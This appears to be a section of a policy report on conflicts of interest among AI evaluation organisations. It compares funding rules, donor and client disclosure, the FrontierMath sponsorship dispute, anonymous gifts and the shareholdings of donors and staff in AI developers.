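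METR has supplied unusually direct evidence that free access can affect an evaluator's conduct. In spring 2026 it assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and its judgement calls. It offered the companies a silent exit and set a relatively high bar for contesting their redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions.

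This admission is credible because an organisation has little reason to invent one like it. It does not show that the findings were wrong, or how different the report would otherwise have been. But METR had taken no fee from any of the four companies, so refusing payment evidently does not stop an evaluator from wanting to keep developers cooperative. METR has also been criticised for its ties to the industry despite refusing payment. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) names David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, in connection with that criticism.

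In-kind support is easier to manage once an evaluator identifies which parts of it could be bought. An evaluator with enough donors could pay for tokens for public models, and METR already buys some of its own computing power. But only the developer can provide access to its unreleased models and internal information. Of the 22 assessments listed in *Featured Research*, METR labels 19 as partnerships with companies. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) so that anyone can run the models. UA.News reported that METR now has employee-level access at Anthropic. That access is probably worth much less in cash than $600,000 of credits, but METR could not replace it.

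### Four hard cases

The table applies each organisation's published wording to four offers. Where the wording does not settle a case, the entry gives the likeliest reading.

| Offer | METR | IAPS | FAR.AI | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free tokens from a developer | Accepts | Refuses, if tokens count as funding | Accepts, probably outside the cap | Accepts for a contracted evaluation, otherwise unclear |
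| Government contract | Accepts | Outside its stated sources of money | Accepts without limit | Accepts at fair market value |
| One-off prize from a developer | Refuses | Refuses | Counts it towards the 10% | Refuses if it evaluates the developer or expects to |
| Fellowship that a developer pays for through the evaluator | Refuses | Refuses | Counts it towards the 10% | Refuses if it evaluates the developer or expects to |

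A cap based on revenue can miss free tokens. Suppose the organisation with $9 million of other revenue and $1 million from developers also receives $600,000 of free credits. Its accounts may still show a developer share of 10%, but the share is 15% if it counts the credits at list price. An organisation that wants its cap to measure dependence should count them. Free tokens are also hard to classify under Apollo's rule. Tokens that it uses up in a contracted evaluation are a tool for the job, but tokens for its other research look much like the miscellaneous grants that it refuses.

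Most of these rules allow government contracts, perhaps too readily. METR's contract with the European AI Office, for example, is consistent with its rule against company money. Under a cap like FAR.AI's, a paid government contract also lets an organisation accept more developer money, since $2 million from a ministry raises the limit by $222,000. But a government can have its own interest in a finding. An evaluator that takes a regulator's money has a conflict of interest if someone asks it to judge how well that regulator assesses models. Barnes has also pointed out that political considerations affect what government bodies may do and that these bodies may not outlast an administration, so income from them may be less secure than it looks.

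A developer that awards a prize for finished work cannot take it back if the next report is unfavourable, so a prize creates less dependence than a contract of the same size. It can still push an organisation over its cap on developer funding by accident. An organisation with $9 million of other revenue and $800,000 of developer contracts is within its cap, but a $500,000 prize from a developer would raise the developer share to 12.6%, and the organisation would have to decline the prize or drop a contract. If the prize goes to a researcher personally, a rule about the organisation's revenue doesn't cover it. Apollo's recusal rule might not cover it either, since money already received is arguably not a financial interest in the company that paid it. Evaluators could require staff to report such prizes and keep the recipients off assessments of the developer that awarded them for a year or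 two.

In a company-funded fellowship, a developer pays for a researcher to spend a year at an evaluator. How the evaluator should treat the fellowship depends even more on whom the developer pays. If the money passes through the evaluator, it is a restricted grant, and the table applies. If the developer pays the fellow directly, the evaluator receives no money and may break no rule, but it gets a researcher's work for free. Five fellows who would each cost $200,000 a year to employ provide $1 million worth of labour, which is as much as the organisation in the example may take from developers in cash. Some fellows may also hope that their sponsor will hire them afterwards. An evaluator that accepts fellows can count their salaries as in-kind support and exclude them from working on any assessment of the company that pays them.

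## Publishing donors and paid contracts

Outsiders can check whether an organisation follows its own rules on money only if they know where the money came from. US law requires charities to publish a good deal about their finances, but it lets most of them keep their donors' names private and requires almost no disclosure about their clients. Outsiders otherwise depend on what an organisation chooses to publish and how soon.

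### What US law makes public

A charity's Form 990 shows its total income from contributions and from selling services, its spending, assets, debts and leaders' pay, and whether it has a written conflict of interest policy. Donors appear on an attachment called Schedule B. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) require a charity to list the name, address and total contributions of everyone who gave $5,000 or more during the year.

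Many charities can use a higher threshold. A charity need only list donors who gave more than 2% of its contributions if it gets at least a third of its support from the general public and government, as the tax rules measure it, or is in its first five years as a publicly supported charity. For METR, which received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, the threshold would be about $272,000. In theory, fifty people could have given $270,000 each without METR having to name them, even to the tax authority.

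Charities generally do not have to make public the donor names they report to the IRS, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. Political organisations and private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, do have to disclose their contributors. Any contributors named in an organisation's original application for tax exemption are also public. The rest of Schedule B is public unless it would clearly identify a donor, so a reader can learn, for example, that one unnamed person supplied half of a charity's contributions. But the reader may have to ask the charity for the schedule, because copies from Guidestar, a charity database, leave it out, according to the law firm Adler & Colvin's *Exempt Organizations Can Redact Donor Identifying Information From IRS Form 990*.

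Clients are even harder to identify than donors. Schedule B excludes fees for services, and organisations report service income on Form 990 by broad category. An evaluator could earn 40% of its income from one AI developer without naming that developer anywhere in its return, although readers can sometimes estimate the evaluator's total contract income.

Sometimes a donor can be identified from its own tax return, because US foundations and other large charities list the grants they make. If the money comes through a donor-advised fund, the charity that runs the fund reports the grant to the evaluator but not which account holder recommended it. Returns can also be filed long after a gift is made. A charity whose financial year matches the calendar year can, with an extension, file as late as the following November, so a gift made in January 2025 might not appear in a return until November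 2026.

Fiscal sponsorship can hide a project's early funding from readers who look only at the new organisation's own returns. For most of 2022, FAR.AI was a project of the charity Players Philanthropy Fund, and *We are committed to transparency* directs readers to that charity's return and audited accounts for the period. MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, operated under the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative before 2024. MATS's own filing for 2023 is a Form 990-N, a short electronic notice for very small organisations that contains almost no financial information.

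A public benefit corporation (PBC) is an ordinary taxable company, so it does not file a Form 990. Its tax return is confidential, and private US companies seldom have to publish accounts. Delaware, where many US companies are registered, requires a PBC to report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but does not require it to make the report public. An evaluator that changes from a charity into a PBC may therefore stop publishing returns just as it becomes able to take investors' money. For companies such as Goodfire, voluntary disclosure is the main source of information about customers and investors.

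### What a full disclosure contains

A useful disclosure lists who paid, how much, for what, and what the payer got in return. The table gives these details for an invented grant and an invented contract.

| Item | Grant | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The Hill family, through a donor-advised fund | Developer A |
| Amount | $400,000 | Between $100,000 and $150,000 |
| Period | January 2027 to December 2028 | March to May 2027 |
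| Purpose | Research on monitoring AI agents | Testing an unreleased model for deception |
| Restrictions | The evaluator may spend it only on this research | Developer A owns the raw results; the evaluator may publish a summary |
| Data and model access | None | The evaluator uses the model for four weeks; Developer A receives the test questions but not the answers |
| Who may see drafts | Nobody outside the evaluator | Developer A has ten working days to read the draft and may remove trade secrets |

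Organisations should name whoever decided to give the money, even when another charity sent it. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists the largest gift of 2025 as $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, "via National Philanthropic Trust". A second gift from Coefficient Giving came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. If MATS had named only the charities that sent the money, the two gifts would have appeared to come from unrelated funders. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 74% of the $20.9 million in cash that MATS lists for that year. Good Ventures, a foundation closely linked to Coefficient Giving, gave another 22%.

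Organisations seldom have a good reason to withhold the exact amount of a grant. The price of a contract, however, may reveal an evaluator's rates to its next client. Publishing a price range protects that information, but the range has to be narrow enough to be informative. "Over $100,000" could mean 1% of an evaluator's income or most of it. Readers also need to know the period the money covers, since a $3 million grant over three years creates less dependence than the same amount over one.

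Developers give evaluators access, but a developer that commissions a test may also receive the questions, the answers or the right to decide who else can use the test. An entry should say who reads drafts, for how long, and whether they can demand changes or only suggest them. It should also list any concessions to the developer. For example, METR disclosed that in its risk assessment of four developers it had tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. A reader who wanted to know which company was safest would need that information.

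Minimum amounts keep a donor list short, but they also make it easier to hide money. The IRS adds together all of a donor's gifts of $1,000 or more before applying its threshold, and a voluntary list should do something similar so that donors can't stay off it by giving in instalments. Payments from AI developers should be listed whatever their size. An organisation that received nothing from developers in a given year should say so, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a payment was left out by mistake.

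In the coin-jar experiments, people who were told only that an adviser had a conflict of interest could not judge how far to discount the advice. Entries of this kind also partly address that problem, because an amount and a list of the client's rights give readers some basis for judging.

### Epoch AI, MATS, METR and FAR.AI compared

The four organisations in the next table all publish information about their finances, but they disclose quite different things. The table covers each organisation's main funding or transparency page, and the tax returns that FAR.AI posts on its page. Some of the organisations publish more details elsewhere.

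| Item | Epoch AI | MATS | METR | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors named | Those who gave $70,000 or more | Yes, including one gift of $400 | Many, but not all | No |
| Amounts | Exact, with one exception | Exact for cash | No | Annual totals in tax returns |
| Dates | Month | Mostly the exact day | No | Year |
| Purpose of gifts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Clients | Named, with year and topic but no price | None listed | European AI Office, no price | A promise to publish developers' share of revenue |
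| Free credits or tokens | Not listed | Listed, mostly with a value | Companies named, no value | Not listed |
| Who may see drafts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Epoch AI's *Funders* confirms the $70,000 threshold. Coefficient Giving has given Epoch about $47.8 million since June 2022, or 96% of all the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Of that, $22.7 million arrived in October 2026. The 96% share matters for judging whether Epoch could risk displeasing its main donor, and readers can't calculate a similar share from METR's list.

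Epoch also names its clients, which is rarer than naming donors. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as investment firms and government bodies. METR is listed too, as a client for a software engineering benchmark in 2025, so the list also reveals ties between evaluators. However, the list gives no prices, and Epoch may omit engagements worth less than $30,000 "for simplicity", even though it commits on the same page to disclose any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. A developer could therefore pay for several small projects without appearing on the list. There is a similar gap for donors, because Epoch refers to donations of $70,000 or more and does not say whether it adds up separate gifts from one person.

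MATS handles free computing best. It values its access to OpenAI's products at $120,000 in 2026, a Google award at $100,000 in 2025 and credits from Anthropic at $35,000 in 2024, so a reader who counts such gifts as developer money can add them to the cash. Its donor list still has gaps. It includes $50,000 from Schwab Charitable in 2025 and $44,000 from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both are large providers of donor-advised funds, and MATS does not name the people behind the gifts and may not know who they are.

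METR names more than a dozen foundations, pooled funds and individuals, then thanks "many others". Some entries do not name the donors, such as "individuals from Jane Street", a trading firm. METR has published the size of particular grants, including $17 million from the Audacious Project, but the main list omits amounts, so readers cannot use it to rank funders. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", and applies them to information about funding and relationships with AI developers, among other things. The published list may therefore be incomplete, though this does not mean METR is hiding an important donor.

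FAR.AI has instead posted its tax returns for 2022 to 2024 and its application for tax exemption. These documents have more authority than a web page, because a charity signs its return under penalty of perjury, but they omit most of what a reader would want to know about donors and clients. FAR.AI promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for for-profit developers, but gives no figure alongside that promise. It also warns that confidentiality agreements often prevent it from commenting on its engagements, including tests of unreleased models. Readers could use the revenue fraction to check whether FAR.AI was keeping to its 10% cap, but not to find out whether Google was a client when they read a FAR.AI report on a Google model. For that, they rely on FAR.AI's separate promise to state in each publication whether paid consulting informed it.

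### FrontierMath and the cost of late disclosure

The best-documented failure of disclosure in this field concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original mathematics problems that Epoch announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, which typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. Models available at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. Because the problems were unpublished, readers had reason to think that no model could have seen them in training.

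OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several potential funders before OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had funded an earlier pilot. OpenAI owned the commissioned problems and received the problems and their solutions, apart from a set that Epoch later held back. Epoch could test any company's model on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

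Under the contract, Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its new model, o3, on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. On the same day, a fifth version of the FrontierMath paper appeared with a new footnote, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark."

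The footnote came six weeks late, and its word "support" could have meant money, advice or free tokens. Epoch did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the solutions. Readers needed to know both facts to interpret the 25.2% score, because OpenAI had run that test itself.

Many of the mathematicians did not learn of OpenAI's role from the footnote either. In January 2025 a contractor who had worked with Epoch complained on an online forum that contributors had not been told about it. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised. Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier.

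That explanation covers only part of what went wrong. Epoch AI acknowledged later that month that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, as long as it did not name the company. Epoch AI concedes in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it had told only the contributors who explicitly asked. Although the contract kept OpenAI's name from the public, many contributors did not know that any AI company was involved because of Epoch's own practice. Contributors had the strongest claim to be told early, because a mathematician who would have refused to help an AI company cannot take back a problem already contributed, while readers who learn of the funding late can still revise their view of a score.

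Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train its models on the materials. A verbal promise is hard to enforce, and outsiders could not check this one. It also covered only training, and a company can benefit from a test in other ways, for example by running several versions of a model on the questions and developing the one that does best. Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had used its access when training o3 and had received no reply when he published. A later statement attributed to OpenAI denied that FrontierMath data had guided o3's development at all.

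There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it without an independent test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that the presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch and any direct or indirect use of the material in training. Readers should have had that information in December.

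### What the holdout could detect

Epoch's technical remedy was a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If a model had memorised solutions, it should do markedly worse on these 50 than on problems of similar difficulty whose solutions OpenAI held. Epoch had not finished the holdout set when it described the plan in January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced its score.

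In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the holdout an illusion because OpenAI would still have the questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them. He was right that this was feasible. At a few hours to a few days per problem, fifty problems would probably take one expert less than a year, a small expense for a company of OpenAI's size. The holdout would therefore not have stopped deliberate cheating, but it still helped prevent solution files from ending up in training data by accident.

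Even then, 50 problems is a small sample. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems would usually score between about 13% and 37% on 50 of them, just by chance. A large advantage from memorised solutions would show up, but one of five percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3. Under its contract, Epoch was free to test any model, and it has since published its own evaluations of OpenAI models on the private problems. But Romer's broader point about access holds, because other companies could not get the questions without OpenAI's consent.

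If Epoch had published an entry like the invented contract above in November 2024, the dispute would probably have been much smaller. A few lines would have been enough to say that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the problems, held most of the solutions and controlled who else could see them. An evaluator can secure the right to publish such an entry before it signs a contract, when it can still refuse the work. Once the work has begun, the client can delay permission until a convenient date, such as the launch of its own model.

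An organisation should tell contributors about the funder and its access before they agree to take part, and tell readers in the same document that reports the first result. A funding page updated once a year helps show how dependent the organisation is on its funders overall, but it is too slow to inform either group in time.

### Whether Epoch has kept its commitments

After the dispute, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. In June 2025 its director, Jaime Sevilla, added that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equitable access to them, and clearly name each benchmark's funders when releasing it.

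Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it, and refers readers to a conflict of interest statement. OpenAI commissioned Tier 4, the hardest set of problems. Sevilla had disclosed this when he made the promise about ownership, which applied only to later benchmarks.

The first real test was FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced the pilot, names the funder in its first line as Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Epoch also committed to granting access uniformly and giving no company exclusive access. When the full benchmark launched in July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* stated that Epoch alone owned it and that only OpenAI had so far bought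 access to the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions.

OpenAI again had access that its competitors lacked, but the terms were better. Any company could buy the same access, and nobody could memorise the solutions because none existed. A verifier still gives a company a real advantage in developing a model, because it can check thousands of attempts automatically. A high fee could also make access unequal in practice, and Epoch does not give the price.

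On this evidence, Epoch has kept its public promises about ownership, access and naming funders. The evidence is Epoch's own account, but OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences could easily contradict it. Epoch's promise to contributors is harder to judge. Mathematicians who joined after the pilot could have read the terms online, but an outsider would have to ask those who joined earlier what Epoch told them, because nothing it has published shows this.

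Epoch still does not disclose some of the amounts it receives. It has never published what OpenAI paid for the original benchmark, and its list of funders gives no amount for OpenAI's purchase of the verifiers. The Schmidt Sciences grant for the Open Problems pilot is the only donation listed without an amount. These omissions do not break Epoch's promise, which was to disclose sponsorship and access, not amounts.

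Epoch also lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI in 2026. In June of that year, Epoch released a new version of the benchmark that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, affecting 42% of the set. The entry is too short to show whether the audit led to these corrections or whether OpenAI saw them before other companies did. There may be an ordinary explanation, and a line on the audit's purpose and who received its findings would be enough to provide it.

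### Anonymous donors

Some donors will give only if the public never learns their names. The fullest arguments about whether to accept such gifts come from campaign groups, which try to change policy or win elections and do not claim to be neutral.

PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, has defended accepting anonymous gifts. It would prefer to publish every donation, but a large fraction of the money available to it comes only if it promises not to name the donors publicly. It says donors can have legitimate reasons for wanting anonymity. An employee of an AI company may fear retaliation from their employer. A donor who also supports political candidates may worry that industry-funded groups will target those candidates. Others want to avoid requests from other charities, or simply value their privacy.

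PauseAI UK also warns that secret donors could have financial motives. A donor might own shares in one AI company and want the campaign to attack a rival. Someone betting that AI shares will fall might pay for protests that frighten investors, and someone who owns AI shares might like a campaign that makes the technology seem powerful. PauseAI UK therefore requires that it always know who a secret donor is. Complete anonymity would prevent a campaign from favouring a donor, but outsiders could not confirm that the campaign really did not know the donor's identity.

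PauseAI UK checks donors more closely as gifts get larger. Above £1,000, donors give their name and country of residence, and the organisation screens them for sanctions, political exposure and notoriety. Above £10,000, they must also explain where the money came from, whether they are acting for somebody else, and whether they have major financial interests in AI beyond broad investment funds. The four-member board then decides whether to accept the gift. If a donor with a large stake in AI tries to influence strategy, the board returns the gift. The same policy covers advisers who steer other people's donations, since they can have as much influence as the donors.

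This procedure is more careful than many that research organisations have published. Its weakness is that the people applying it need the money. One of the four board members is the group's director, and the other three, though unpaid, are long-standing supporters of its cause. They may be good at spotting a donor who wants to divert the campaign, but a sceptic has to trust their judgement. PauseAI, the group's international counterpart, links to a page showing who gave how much, so at least one closely related group has found public disclosure workable.

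The case against anonymity is stronger when the money is spent on elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises Public First Action, a US group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The group is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt organisation that is allowed to do more political work than a charity. Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors' Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020) explains that since May 2020 such groups have not had to name their donors even to the IRS, although they must keep the names on file in case of an examination.

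Public First Action gave at least $5.5 million to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections and must name their contributors. When a 501(c)(4) such as Public First Action gives to a super PAC, the public record shows the group's name instead of the original donors'. Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million on condition that the money not influence federal elections. Transformer infers that the $5.5 million came from other donors, which is a sound inference if the group respected that condition. Public First Action declined to identify those donors.

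Transformer finds this hard to reconcile with a campaign that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. It contrasts the group with Leading the Future, an opposing super PAC that names all its donors and is backed by the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. However, Leading the Future also funds a 501(c)(4) that keeps its own donors secret. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 openly to one of the safety super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He is right that such structures are common in US politics, but that does not help a voter who wants to know who paid for an advertisement.

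Knowing who the donors are matters more for an evaluator than for a campaigner, because an evaluator's findings are harder to check. People can assess a campaigner's argument for a pause by examining its reasoning, without knowing who funded it. Yet US charities already have roughly the arrangement that PauseAI UK defends, in which the organisation knows its large donors but does not have to tell the public who they are. Any research charity that publishes only some of its donors' names has, in effect, accepted anonymous gifts.

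An evaluator that keeps some donors' names private can still publish how much those donors gave in total, the size of their largest gift, and whether any of them works for an AI developer or owns a significant stake in one. Readers would know most of what they need if, for example, it reported that unnamed donors supplied 6% of its income, that none gave more than 1%, and that an outside accountant had compared the list with the donors' own declarations.

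When a donor does have such a tie, anonymity hides the fact that matters. Some of these donors have very good reasons to want anonymity, such as an employee who fears retaliation. A campaign group may decide it can protect that person and still do its work. An evaluator would do better to decline the gift, as METR already must under its ban on donations from developers' employees.

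## Tracing shares in AI companies held by donors, staff and endowments

A complete list of donors doesn't show what those donors own. Suppose an evaluator takes no money from an AI developer, but the evaluator's largest donor owns a large block of the developer's shares. The donor can give more if the shares rise and may have to cut grants if they collapse, so the evaluator's income depends partly on the developer's share price.

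A donor's shares in an AI developer could affect an evaluator's judgement in two ways. A finding that hurts the developer also shrinks the donor's budget, which matters even if the donor never interferes. A donor who wants the company to succeed may also choose to stop funding its critics, in which case an evaluator could lose the whole grant.

### Donors who own shares

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is an investor in Anthropic and one of the largest funders of AI safety research. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, which is legally separate, recommends many of the foundation's grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article, puts Coefficient Giving's share of tracked AI safety funding at 30% to 40%. This estimate is a rough guess at best, because the article describes the same $336 million first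 as AI safety grants since 2017 and later as grants to all causes since 2011.

The couple moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, according to Forbes reporting summarised by Protos. Forbes estimated the stake's value at $500 million that November and later put it at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. A 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion at the $965 billion valuation Anthropic reached in May 2026. Moskovitz told critics that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, added that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving.

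Both replies can be true and still leave the question open for grantees. After the transfer, Moskovitz can no longer profit from those shares, but any gain is now committed to charity. Organisations that depend on his foundation's grants may therefore have more to gain from Anthropic's success now than when he could have kept the profit. Berger's point also matters little to them, because Good Ventures pays for grants that Coefficient Giving recommends.

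A rough calculation shows how strong this interest is. Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available tax filing, which does not name Anthropic. If its other assets are still worth that much and the Anthropic stake adds $7.7 billion, the stake makes up about 43% of the total. If a harsh report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, the foundation would lose $77 million, or 0.43% of its assets. If it then cut every grant in proportion, an evaluator with a $4 million grant would lose about $17,000.

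Few organisations would soften a report to save $17,000. But if Anthropic's shares became worthless, the same $4 million grant would fall to about $2.3 million. The wealth effect therefore gives grantees a substantial interest in Anthropic's survival, but very little in how the market reacts to a single report. Displeasing the donor is a larger risk, because the grantee could lose the whole grant.

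Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes him as an Anthropic board observer, which would give him a closer view of the company than most shareholders have. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where panels of recommenders assess applications and funders such as Tallinn pay for the grants. The panels help separate him from the choice of recipients, but he still provides his share of the money and can decide how much to give next year.

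According to the same article, Tallinn is the primary funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on their safety practices. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first, but has also downgraded it three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. Neither fact shows whether the funding affects the ratings, because Anthropic may simply have the best practices, and a biased rater can still lower a score. A better test would be for raters without ties to Anthropic to apply the same published criteria. The article also reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and gives input on the rating method. This tie deserves more attention than the funding, because an adviser on the method can influence the ratings directly, while a donor's shares might do so indirectly.

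### Foundations that hold company stock

Moskovitz's foundation has other assets, but the OpenAI Foundation has little besides its stake in OpenAI, which was about 26% of the business in October 2025. OpenAI said at the time that the foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. To spend that much, the foundation must sell shares, borrow against them or receive money from the company.

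The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit business, whose shares fund the foundation's grants. This gives it power over the company that a holder of 0.8% of Anthropic lacks. An evaluator that refuses OpenAI's money therefore has good reason to refuse the foundation's grants too, even though the foundation is a separate nonprofit.

More foundations of this kind may follow. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a recent contribution of 5% of stock to a public benefit fund, which Amodei had listed among the company's costly decisions. If this means 5% of the whole company, the gift would be worth about $48 billion at the May valuation. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates at $37.8 billion. They have not named recipients.

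METR's ban on donations made by or at the direction of developers' employees would block a direct gift from a co-founder who still works at Anthropic. The ban would be harder to apply if the co-founder put money from Anthropic shares into a new foundation and left its trustees to choose the grants. An evaluator can decide now whether its rule depends on who chooses the grant or where the money came from.

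Anthropic's stock-market filing will not reveal every holding that matters. US rules require a company to disclose the shares held by its directors, its top executives and anyone who owns more than 5%. Another investor's 0.8% stake, worth billions of dollars, need not appear, so evaluators will still have to ask their donors what they hold.

### Company money in a pooled fund

A developer can also pay into a fund that someone else distributes. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded £27 million to 60 research projects in eight countries in its first round. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026), written for a company that sells grant-writing software, reports that OpenAI committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also back the Alignment Project, as do government institutes in Canada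 and Australia.

If all of OpenAI's money went into the first round, it supplied about 21% of the money awarded. The average grant was £450,000, so about £93,000 of it would have come from OpenAI. A laboratory with a yearly budget of £1.5 million that spent the whole grant in one year would get 30% of its income from the fund, including about 6 percentage points from OpenAI.

These percentages overstate OpenAI's influence if the institute alone chooses the recipients, because OpenAI could then punish an unwelcome finding only by not contributing to the next round. This protection is weaker if company staff help select projects, or if one company contributes so much that the fund's managers worry about losing its money. A pooled fund's independence is much easier to judge if the fund publishes each company's contribution and the names of the people who select projects.

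Pooling also creates a problem for organisations that promise to take no company money. METR lists the AI Security Institute as a supporter but does not say which budget the support came from. The institute also has taxpayers' money, so the listing is not evidence that OpenAI's contribution reached METR. Naming the budget in the list would settle the question.

### Staff shares, spouses and recusal

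Evaluators hire many people from developers, and people who leave a developer often keep shares they earned there. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* notes that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their past employment does not show that any of them still owns shares, but some may, so an evaluator needs a rule on staff shareholdings.

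An evaluator's own shares can be a much stronger incentive than a donor's. An evaluator who kept $500,000 of shares from a former job at a developer would lose $5,000 if their report cut the developer's value by 1%. In the earlier example, the same fall cost the organisation about $17,000, and no employee lost anything.

Apollo Research's recusal rule applies to anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in the organisation under evaluation. Apollo decides who meets that description, so an outsider cannot tell whether a spouse's shares, an unexercised option or a pending job offer would count. The rule also covers only interests in the company under evaluation. A researcher who owns shares in OpenAI could apparently evaluate an Anthropic model, even though a damaging report on Anthropic might make those shares more valuable.

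METR's website summary of its conflict policy does not set a limit on shareholdings or explain when METR removes somebody from an assessment, but it refers readers to a full policy. METR promises to disclose any remaining conflicts in its assessments of companies, which is useful because readers can see a conflict in the report it might affect. It is less clear whether the promise covers METR's general research, such as its comparisons of the length of tasks that different developers' models can complete, which can also affect a company's reputation.

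One proposal for AI audits would replace such judgements with a fixed rule that lead auditors may hold no direct equity in the company they audit. This is easier to check than Apollo's rule, since a lead auditor either owns the shares or does not. It is also narrower, because it allows shares held through an investment fund and doesn't cover the rest of the team, even though a team of three may do a whole assessment in this field. US rules for financial auditors are stricter about who is covered. They bar everyone on the audit team from directly owning any of the client's shares, and they count shares owned by a spouse or dependant as the auditor's own.

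A ban on staff holding equity is hard to enforce while developers are private companies, because former employees of a developer may be unable to sell their shares when they want to. Recusal is then the only practical choice. Once a developer's shares trade on a stock exchange and any initial restrictions on sale have ended, an evaluator can reasonably give staff a deadline to sell.

Staff can also have ties to a developer other than shares. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for cooling-off periods when people move between industry and auditing in either direction. Unlike selling shares, a cooling-off period addresses the hope of being hired. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, for not covering recent employment, past consulting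 and pending job offers. He also objects that AEF-1 is lenient about family and friends and allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem with an invented family. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's investment. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and founds an evaluator that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job with a far higher salary and as much equity as he gave up. He would comply with a rule about current shareholdings, because he owns no shares. The example is extreme, but an evaluator can test its own policy against it by asking which rule would stop each step.

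Family ties also connect funders to developers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. The marriage would be an obvious reason to keep him out of any grant decision that affects Anthropic. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the independence of an evaluator several steps away whose staff have no part in those decisions.

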